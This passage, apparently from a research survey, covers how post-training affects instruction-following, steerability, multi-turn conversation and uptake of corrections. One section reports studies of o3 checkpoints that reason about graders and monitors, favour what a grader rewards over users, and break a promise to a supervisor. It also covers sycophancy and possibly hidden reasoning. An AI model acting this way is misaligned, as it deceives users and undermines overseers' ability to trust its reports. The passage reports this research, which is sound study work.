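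Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model. If an answer earns $V > 0$ from the constraint checks, its final reward is $V + 1$ when the reward model's score exceeds a threshold and $V - 0.5$ when it doesn't. An answer that earns nothing from the checks gets no bonus. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it gets 2 and a useless answer that meets it gets 0.5. A good answer that narrowly misses the constraint gets 0, so it still scores lower than the useless one.

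This version recovered most of the lost quality, scoring 31.6 on AlpacaEval, but it scored 86.1% on IFEval and only 30% on IFBench. The paper describes the instruction-following scores as slightly lower, which understates the drop on IFBench, where about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints was lost.

### Requests that arrive late or can't be computed

Before a training conversation starts, someone must have written the program that checks each constraint. Checkable rewards can still help with a constraint that the user adds later. IFBench includes a version in which the user first gets an ordinary answer and then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. One 7B model scored 71.7% on these rewrites after training only on single requests, and 72.9% after training on a mixture of single requests and rewrites.

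The rewrite test is still much simpler than a real exchange in which a user changes course. Its checker tests whether the rewrite meets the new constraint but doesn't compare the two drafts. If the tenant in the earlier example asked for a letter without commas, a rewrite could pass even if it lost the date of the breakdown along with the commas. The user in the test also never withdraws a constraint, replaces it with an incompatible one, or realizes from the draft that the request was wrong.

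Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints are hard to verify and that the ones they use can seem contrived. *VerIF* (2025) combines two kinds of checks: code verifies constraints such as length, and a reasoning model judges those that concern style or content. A model trained with both scored 54.0% on the third turn of Multi-IF, a benchmark of multi-turn instructions, compared with 46.0% without the reasoning model's judgments and 52.0% without the code. On CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, removing the judge lowered the score by 13 points, while removing the code did not lower it.

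A judge of this kind could at least try to assess whether a response follows an instruction like "firmer, but not like a lawyer". But its verdict is subjective, and a model can learn to exploit it just as it can exploit a reward model's score.

### What to report alongside the gains

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the loss of instruction-following as part of a "tax" on this kind of training, along with overconfidence and greater exposure to attacks and privacy leaks. They consider verifiable rewards effective and think these problems are neither inevitable nor unique to the method. They criticize developers for reporting the gains without measuring the problems that accompany them.

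The best illustration is their own test of factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning left 63. The reasoning model had mostly stopped abstaining, but both models were about 17% accurate on the questions that all the compared models attempted. This makes the model less honest and also harder for users to control, because "I don't know" prompts them to supply a missing fact or ask something else.

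Tu and colleagues ask that anyone claiming a gain from verifiable rewards

- give the trained model and its baseline the same number of attempts, and show how accuracy changes with that number over at least three runs,
- report how often each model abstains and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and, where a language model does the grading, test whether rewording its instructions changes the scores,
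- check whether the models had already seen the benchmark, and include one benchmark that they hadn't.

The last demand is relevant to the MathIF experiments, which used Qwen models. When given the first 80% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 58% of the time on MATH-500, a popular benchmark, but never on AIME 2025, which suggests that it had memorized MATH-500 problems. Fu and colleagues' main result still holds under this check, since reinforcement learning alone also raised the general 7B model's score on AIME 2025, from 2.0% to 8.8%.

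The position paper is less careful about instruction-following. It reports no new experiment on it and relies on work by Fu and colleagues, among others. It says that its minimum standard requires either a reward for following instructions or a separate test of it, but its final statement of the standard includes neither. A developer could therefore meet all three requirements above and still release a model that had become harder to direct.

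### Do newer models still lose compliance?

It isn't settled whether reasoning training weakens instruction-following in models released in 2026. Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis as saying that scores have improved unevenly over time and that new frontier models still don't always do well. This is evidence that the problem persists, but not that reasoning training causes it, because a finished model has been through many training stages, and a later one may have repaired damage done by an earlier one. Only scores from before and after the reasoning stage would show its effect, and companies rarely publish them.

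Recent research has also moved away from a single verdict on whether reasoning helps or hurts instruction-following. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) examines which types of constraint a model meets more or less often when it reasons first. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests whether models follow an instruction not to reason, which goes directly against their training. Its settings range from encouraging reasoning, to switching it off and asking for only the answer, to writing the opening words of the answer for the model. The study found that models keep reasoning when told not to.

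### Learning what the grader rewards

So far, the model seems to have become worse at following the user's constraints because the reward ignored them. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, raises the more troubling possibility that a model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and put that ahead of what the user wants. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output.

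In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model. These were copies saved at successive points during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. As training progressed, the model's written reasoning referred more often to how the task might be scored or monitored. The rise also occurred in a test where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

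A model can write about a grader without acting on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and watched whether its behavior followed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

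$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. If 80% of programs have the feature in the first copy and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. Setting the two against each other is necessary because a model told only about the grader might reasonably assume that users want the same thing.

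Across four o3 checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

The effect also appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

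*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, contains the result most relevant to steering, though it is also the least systematic. A user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4. The researchers chose this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In the systematic tests, "users" meant programmers worldwide and their supposed taste in code, rather than a person making a request in the conversation. Højmark and colleagues also note that they studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks.

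These checkpoints also differed from the o3 that people used. OpenAI reports that between the late checkpoint and the released model, the share of samples with reasoning about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in one test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns. That figure includes only written reasoning, and OpenAI hasn't ruled out that training taught the model to leave such reasoning unwritten.

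## What instruction tuning does to a model's ability to adapt to its prompt

Comparing a released assistant with its base model, the text predictor it started from, shows the overall effect of post-training. Outside researchers can do this for many open models because the developers release both versions.

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example pastes in three old letters and asks for the complaint in the same voice. The assistant has to depart from its default way of writing complaints. In-context steerability is a model's ability to shift from its default to a new pattern, person or point of view that the prompt shows or describes. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term to separate this ability from capability elicitation, in which examples only bring out a skill the model already has. For instance, a base model given three English sentences with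 French translations can infer that it should translate a fourth, but it learned French in training. The assistant could not have learned this tenant's style in training, so it has to pick it up from the letters.

### Predicting one traveler's choices

To measure in-context steerability, Sorensen and colleagues compiled Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks consist of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgments of offensive comments. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as haikus, or draws from a random process, such as a biased coin. Each task gives a description and a series of examples, and the model has to predict each output from the preceding text.

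In one task, a simulated traveler repeatedly chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. The traveler first takes a $500 flight lasting almost 12 hours over a $1,270 flight lasting four and a half, which suggests that they care about price. But two choices later, they pay $860 for a flight with a stop when a shorter, nonstop one costs $790. A steerable model should revise its guess about the traveler and remain unsure.

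Sorensen and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best. The table shows the number of comparisons in which tuning made a statistically significant difference.

| Test | Comparisons | Worse after tuning | No clear change | Better after tuning |
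|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Suite, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Spectrum Suite, probability of the right free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General ability, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts for the two accuracy rows each fall one short of the total. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what developers train assistants for.

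These counts show how often tuning hurt, but not how much. On the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues reserved for testing, average accuracy across the three families was about 43% both before and after tuning. Tuning mostly damaged the probabilities the models gave to each option. The researchers measured this with the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual choice. In one task, the models predicted which of three flights a traveler took, and giving each flight a probability of one third would score 1.10. Gemma's base version scored 1.32 and its tuned version 4.06, which correspond to typical probabilities of 27% and under 2% for the correct flight. Gemma's accuracy only fell from 41.2% to 40.6%, but the tuned version was far more confident when it was wrong. Llama's loss on this task didn't rise.

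Overconfidence is still a problem for steering, because an assistant that is nearly certain what a user wants has little reason to ask. Sorensen and colleagues similarly argue that agents should act alone when they are justifiably confident of a user's preference and ask for direction otherwise.

The same tuning greatly improved scores on ordinary tests. On IFEval, Gemma rose from 43.6% to 80.6%, Qwen from 72.6% to 87.1% and Llama from 29.6% to 79.3%. All three also gained 12 to 14 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

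### How Spectrum Tuning works

The training method that Sorensen and colleagues propose uses no reward. It starts from a base model and goes through the training tasks once:

1. Take a task's description and put its examples after it in random order.
2. For about one sequence in five, leave out the description, so that the model has to work out the task from the examples.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and adjust it to make the actual outputs more probable.

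For a description $z$, inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j)$$

The sum excludes the first output when the description is missing, since the model has nothing to predict it from. When there is a description, the model does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit it. Later outputs train the model to narrow that range using the earlier examples.

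Training a model to minimize its prediction loss can give a different result from rewarding it for correct answers. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model minimizes its expected loss by giving heads a probability of 0.7. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess, guessing heads 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average and always guessing heads earns 0.7, so the reward favors a model that never guesses tails.

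On test tasks from sources outside its training data, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was the same in ten, better in three and worse in two. On free text it mostly matched the base model. Because the method starts from the base model, these results mainly show that it preserves steerability. A variant that started from the instruction-tuned models gives better evidence that it can restore steerability. Before Spectrum Tuning, those models' multiple-choice loss was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models, and afterward it was 1.08 times.

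The varied human data may not have caused the gain in steerability. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on a small set of ordinary capability questions in the same format, steerability was almost the same as with an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. The Spectrum Suite data did produce more varied outputs.

Spectrum-Tuned models follow instructions poorly, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an assistant. Spectrum-Tuned Gemma scored 40.7% on IFEval, about half the score of the instruction-tuned version, and the models often ignored requirements such as "in five words." Sorensen and colleagues did not design the models for chat, and they leave open whether one model can combine the strengths of both methods.

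### A narrow default or a loss of control

An assistant can have a strong default and still be easy to steer. For example, it might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch to vegan ones once a user mentions being vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore separates two effects. Default collapse means a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Steerability loss means explicit instructions to take another perspective become less effective.

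They tested both with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for twelve runs per model. They set aside about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

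A test question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer under each of two instructions, one for each side. The instructions forcefully told the model to follow the stated principle without exception. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1, which was first trained by imitation toward one side and then given a repair step described below.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After repair |
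|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows the requested side in free text (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The last row is much less alarming than the second, because the models still mostly argued for the side the instruction requested when they answered in their own words. The average also includes instructions toward the trained side, which they followed slightly better than before. For instructions toward the opposing side, the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, where 4 means a balanced answer. The near-total failure occurred when the models chose between two given options, which was the format used in training.

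### Recognition loss

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer the instruction calls for, or because it can tell but chooses the other answer. To separate these causes, Dierking and colleagues gave the model a principle and asked which of two answers expressed it. Recognition loss is a decline in the share of questions on which the model identifies the right answer for both principles. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this recognition test, so they attribute only a small share of the lost steerability to refusal.

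The 11% recognition rate complicates this explanation. A model guessing at random would get both principles right on a quarter of the questions, and one that always picked the trained answer would never get both right. The models scored below chance, which suggests that they often picked the trained answer regardless of the question and had not simply forgotten what the principles meant. They could still argue for the opposing side in free-text answers, which supports this reading. Before training, the model was steerable on 88% of questions but recognized the principles on only 76%, so steering doesn't strictly require recognition.

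The repair step was a little more training on recognition questions alone. It restored steerability and left the default mostly in place, although in one of the twelve runs the model returned to favoring the other side. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so the model may also have learned something about the format. Still, the result suggests that a developer may be able to keep a chosen default without giving up steerability.

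### Does more pressure cause a larger loss?

Dierking and colleagues increased the pressure in two ways, by training for longer and by raising $\beta$, the weight given to high scores. The clearest result comes from training GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model remained steerable on more than 80% of questions at $\beta = 0.5$, but on fewer than 25% at $\beta = 20$. Its default had collapsed almost completely at both settings, so the extra pressure mainly reduced steerability.

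They also trained Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from a reward model. On multiple-choice questions, steerability declined at every $\beta$, and faster at higher ones. In free text, longer training reduced steerability but a higher $\beta$ did not, with final scores of 4.31 at $\beta = 10$ and 5.38 at $\beta = 1000$. The evidence is therefore good that longer one-sided training reduces steerability more, but mixed on whether a stronger reward does. They ran each setting only once.

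One proposed remedy for default collapse is stance-distribution matching, which adds a penalty to the reward when the mix of positions in a model's answers differs from the mix the developer chose. In two trial runs, the mix moved closer to its target on one value, while an ordinary reward pushed the model to one side of another value. Whether the method also preserves steerability has not yet been tested.

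### Are preference rewards to blame?

Imitation alone caused the loss in Llama-3.1, so preference rewards aren't necessary for it. But the imitation data was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary instruction data covers many topics and views. Sorensen and colleagues studied ordinary released models, but compared them only before and after post-training, so their results don't show which stage caused the loss.

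In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the stages of post-training using published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the reasoning version, imitation removed 62% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed 4%, and reinforcement learning added 4% back. In the ordinary chat version, imitation removed 38%, DPO 23%, and reinforcement learning 5%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity.

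A model that gives the same answer 16 times may still change it on request, so low diversity doesn't necessarily mean low steerability. If the two do decline together, these results suggest that imitation is the main cause and preference training a secondary one. Imitation could have this effect because, according to *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), a model that can already answer many of its training requests from memory learns to rely less on the text that users supply.

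Imitation can also improve a model's use of its prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how often successive versions of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, failed to recall information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 out of 400 to 58 after imitation, then only to 48 after the later stages. This doesn't contradict the losses on Spectrum Suite, because recalling a stated fact is closer to capability elicitation than to adopting someone else's point of view.

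Preference rewards can make the narrowing worse by hiding disagreement. When Dierking and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preferences used to train a reward model, it still favored the majority's side on nearly every question. At the highest $\beta$, assistants trained with it chose that side by default 93% of the time, about as often as when the preferences were unanimous (92%). With a 55/45 split, they chose it 70% of the time.

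### What this means for plain instructions

Most users say what they want rather than paste in a record of their past choices, and instruction tuning makes models much better at responding to such requests. When Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a short description, such as "name a US state," the tuned versions gave a valid answer more than 70% of the time and the base versions less than 20%. The losses on MathIF came mostly from further training for reasoning, so they don't contradict this.

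Some resistance to the prompt is also desirable. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models in three families were less likely than their base versions to accept a false statement inserted into the prompt. This resistance would lower a model's score on a test that only counted how often it followed its prompt.

Instruction tuning does more harm where people want different things. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the spread of people's answers, found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where opinion was most divided. A user with a common preference may never notice, because the default already suits them. A user with an unusual preference has to state it, and the free-text results from Dierking and colleagues suggest that a model trained hard against that preference will follow the instruction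 less fully.

Many letters would fit a plain instruction like "firmer, but not like a lawyer," and the tenant may need to see several to know which one is right. Across 22 simple tasks, with 100 attempts at each, instruction-tuned Gemma produced an average of 6.2 distinct valid answers from a description alone, while the Spectrum-Tuned version produced 40.5. If the same holds for letters, a tenant who asks the instruction-tuned model for another version may get nearly the same one.

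## Whether models take up corrections

A tenant who asks for another letter and gets nearly the same one will probably write back with more detail. The next draft has to combine the new detail with everything the tenant said earlier. Language models are much worse at meeting requirements spread over several messages than at meeting the same requirements given in one.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

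Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the difference by splitting complete requests across several messages. In one request, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. If a model responds before the user mentions the melting, its answer will be three hours. Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting, so the correct answer is five hours and the model has to abandon its first one.

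The researchers split about 600 requests from six kinds of task into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, the models under test also got each request in a single message, both in full and as a bulleted list of its pieces. The list serves as a control because it would also lack any information lost in the rewording.

These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest of the 15 models:

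| Task | Complete request | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Math word problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all 15 models, spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving the complete request at once. Presenting the pieces together in a list kept 95.1% of the original score, so missing information explains little of the drop. Strong models lost about the same share of their scores as weak ones. Laban and colleagues point out that the scoring even favored the longer conversations, since a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

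They ran each request ten times to find out whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the longer conversations, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points, because the models' worst runs got much worse.

That division partly reflects how the measures work. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. On those tasks, if a model goes from succeeding in ten of ten attempts to five of ten, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. For a user who has only one conversation, the same change halves the chance of success.

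The conversations suggest several causes. Models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own wrong answers. They gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between, and their long replies introduced further assumptions. The study doesn't examine whether answer-quality rewards taught the models to answer early.

In a test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when a final message told it that its earlier answers were wrong and restated the whole request. But the same model scored 90.9 when it got the list of pieces at the start of a new conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so most of the remaining gap must come from the earlier conversation. Telling the model in advance that the request would arrive in pieces raised the score by only about one point, and reducing the randomness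 of its output did little. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model summarize their requirements and to take the summary to a new conversation.

Apart from that final message, the simulated user only adds information. It never withdraws a requirement or says what is wrong with a draft, so the simulation is a limited test of correction. Models also had no trouble when each message could be handled separately, such as when the user supplied a German document for translation two sentences at a time.

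### Newer models and their own earlier replies

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the same team reran its tests on newer models and found that they still lost accuracy, though the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Laban expects larger losses when users change their minds partway through.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. The drop ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete requests but lost 16.4 points, so ranking the models by that score would not have identified the one with the smallest drop.

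The loss can be smaller on other tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models on factual questions that require several documents, which a search system supplied. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the clues arrived one at a time, and unreliability rose by 47%. Part of that loss came from the search system, which sometimes found worse documents when the wording of the question changed.

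Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the damage. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for software commands but fell by 13 for code, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points.

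Some of these reversals would have happened if the model had just tried again. In a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the earlier replies worked much better than a plain second try, although the researchers had chosen conversations that had gone badly. A model's earlier replies can evidently interfere with a later correction, but deleting all of them is not a good general remedy.

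Training may work better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) teaches a model to hold back its answer while a request is incomplete, then trains its final answer toward the one the same model gives when it receives the full request at once. According to the paper, this largely closes the gap without using answers from any other source. The results are consistent across five models, although the test sets contain only about 100 requests per task.

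### Feedback from a source that knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested explicit corrections under better conditions than most users could provide. A model answers a question, and if it is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explains the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini is given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution, but a filter removes the final answer from its explanation. The first model then tries again and can see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. This repeats until it answers correctly or has had ten rounds of feedback.

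The nine tasks were two sets of competition-style math problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two trivia sets, two broad multiple-choice exams, a graduate-level science test called GPQA, and two kinds of five-digit multiplication, one of which used the rules of base-16 arithmetic. The five models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models.

Good feedback clearly helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and accuracy then leveled off below the ceiling, which is an estimate of what a model would score if it used all the feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25% below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. No model exceeded 20% on the base-16 multiplication, although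 the ceiling was also lower there.

The shortfall on GPQA is the most informative because each question has four options. A model that avoided every option already marked wrong would be right by its fourth attempt, even without understanding any of the feedback. The models evidently didn't do this reliably. On the two broad multiple-choice exams, they often kept choosing the same one or two options for many rounds.

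Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved on four of the tasks. It attributed 63 to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", where the feedback was good but the model failed to use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The term is somewhat misleading because it covers both ignoring a correction and trying to follow it but making a new mistake. On AIME, where o4-mini gave every failure this label, some of the problems may have been too hard for Claude 3.7.

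Another doubt is whether the corrections are valid, since a model's persistence counts as resistance only if they are. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answered wheat. After feedback hinting at a different cereal, it answered wheat again, citing the high-yielding varieties developed by the agronomist Norman Borlaug. The benchmark marks this wrong, but many histories of the Green Revolution begin with Borlaug's wheat.

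The researchers looked for causes of models' resistance to correction and mostly ruled them out. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not resist corrections more. Neither the popularity of a topic, measured by Wikipedia page views, nor the number of reasoning steps a problem required made a consistent difference. Different models also failed to correct their answers on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain the resistance.

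Making the model's output more random with each round barely helped. Having the model write 25 answers each round and discarding those it had already given raised accuracy, though still not to the ceiling. However, a program outside the model kept track of the wrong answers, so this method did not make the model itself any better at using corrections.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a more specific problem in small models that act as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands ("calls") to other software. When a call fails, the call and its error message are usually added to the model's context, the text it reads before acting again. In six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the models more likely to repeat the failed call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from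 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

The model might have misunderstood the error message, or it might have been copying text that was now in front of it. To separate these, Gumaan also measured what happened when a neutral acknowledgment replaced the error message. For a context $C$ and a failed call $a$, the total change is the sum of two terms:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{\pi(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}$$

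Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the call. The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the context, and it accounts for 83% of the increase. The second term is the effect of learning that the call failed. This effect was small, and in a program-repair test it slightly reduced repetition, as it should.

This explains why some obvious remedies failed. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not usefully reduce the probability that it would. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the error. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

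These models are very small by current standards, and copying weakened as they got larger, so the figures don't apply to leading assistants. Still, Jiang and colleagues also showed their models every earlier wrong answer, and they did not rule out copying as a cause. Copying would be consistent with the success of discarding repeated answers.

### Objections that are wrong

In the feedback and failed-call experiments, the correction was nearly always valid, so a model could do well by always accepting it. But users are often mistaken, and a model that accepts a mistaken correction makes an error.

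| | Assistant changes its answer | Assistant keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correction is valid | Correction uptake | Stubbornness |
| The correction is invalid | Sycophancy | Justified resistance |

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) similarly treats sycophancy (responding to unsupported pressure) and stubbornness (failing to respond to evidence) as opposite failures. A reward based only on whether the answer changed can't distinguish the two rows of the table.

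Suppose users raise 100 objections, 40 of them valid, and any change an assistant makes to its answer is exactly the one the user asked for. One assistant always changes its answer and another never does. A third is more discerning and changes its answer after 30 of the valid objections and 10 of the invalid ones. The table shows how many points each assistant would receive if every rewarded outcome were worth one point.

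| Assistant | Reward for changing | Reward for keeping | Reward for ending up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always changes | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Never changes | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Discerning | 40 | 60 | 80 |

A reward for changing an answer after an objection gives the highest score to an assistant that always gives in. During training, it would reinforce every attempt that accepted an invalid objection. Developers could create such a reward unintentionally by using thumbs-up ratings given after an objection, because people who object usually think they are right.

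Rewarding correct final answers favors an assistant that can tell valid objections from invalid ones. But a model that can't tell them apart does best by always changing its answer if most objections are valid, and never changing it if most are invalid. If 60 of 100 objections were valid, always changing would earn 60 and never changing would earn 40. With 40 valid objections, those rewards would be reversed. The mix of objections in the training data would therefore determine whether such a model became sycophantic or stubborn.

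Many tests measure only one row of the table. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through the stages of training. It distinguishes between "regressive" changes (right to wrong) and "progressive" changes (wrong to right), but focuses on the regressive ones. *FIGS* (2026) points out that two existing benchmarks, SycEval and SYCON Bench, record whether a model changed its position but not whether it should have. Of 40 flagged SycEval responses examined in the paper, 9 were valid corrections.

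Current models differ widely in how well they resist invalid objections. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student submits a correct solution to an engineering problem about forces in a structure and insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5%. The models differed less in their ability to solve the problems, and some rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved. An assistant that never accepted corrections could also score well on this test.

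### Asking "Are you sure?"

*Room to Reconsider* measures both rows with the same objection. After a model answers a multiple-choice question, the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The message contains no evidence, so the model has to work out whether the objection is valid.

Qwen3-4B first answered 66% of the questions correctly. When it was challenged and could write up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) before its final answer, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would lose about 90 right answers and correct about 147 wrong ones. This is a net gain of 5.7 percentage points, but a test that counted only the lost answers would have made the challenge look harmful.

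In general, if a model is right with probability $a$, abandons right answers at rate $k$ and corrects wrong ones at rate $c$, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

The challenge raises accuracy when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, about 76% here. A more accurate model starts with more right answers that it could abandon and fewer wrong ones that it could fix, so the same $c$ and $k$ can raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

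The length of the reply mattered a great deal. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. This qualifies the earlier experiment, in which editing the model's internal state suppressed caving and correction together, because that experiment read the model's answer without letting it reason first. With long replies, the internal signals that predicted a correction no longer helped to predict caving, which suggests that the two are easier to separate when a model can write enough to check its work.

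The models' concessions did not reliably predict whether they changed their answers. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. Rewarding a model for sounding receptive could therefore change its concessions without improving its answers. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

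### Training on corrective feedback

In *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2025) trained models directly to use corrections. Their method, CORGI, works on writing tasks with constraints that a program or a trained classifier can check. In one example, the model must complete a sentence with exactly four words, the last of which is "first". An automated critic scores each attempt from 0 to 1 and reports what is wrong, for instance that the text is too long. The model then tries again, with up to four attempts in total during training.

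The reward for the session is the best score in it:

$$r = \max_i s_i$$

A session with attempts scoring 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would therefore earn a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning makes everything the model wrote in a successful session more likely, including an early attempt that scored badly but led to a better one.

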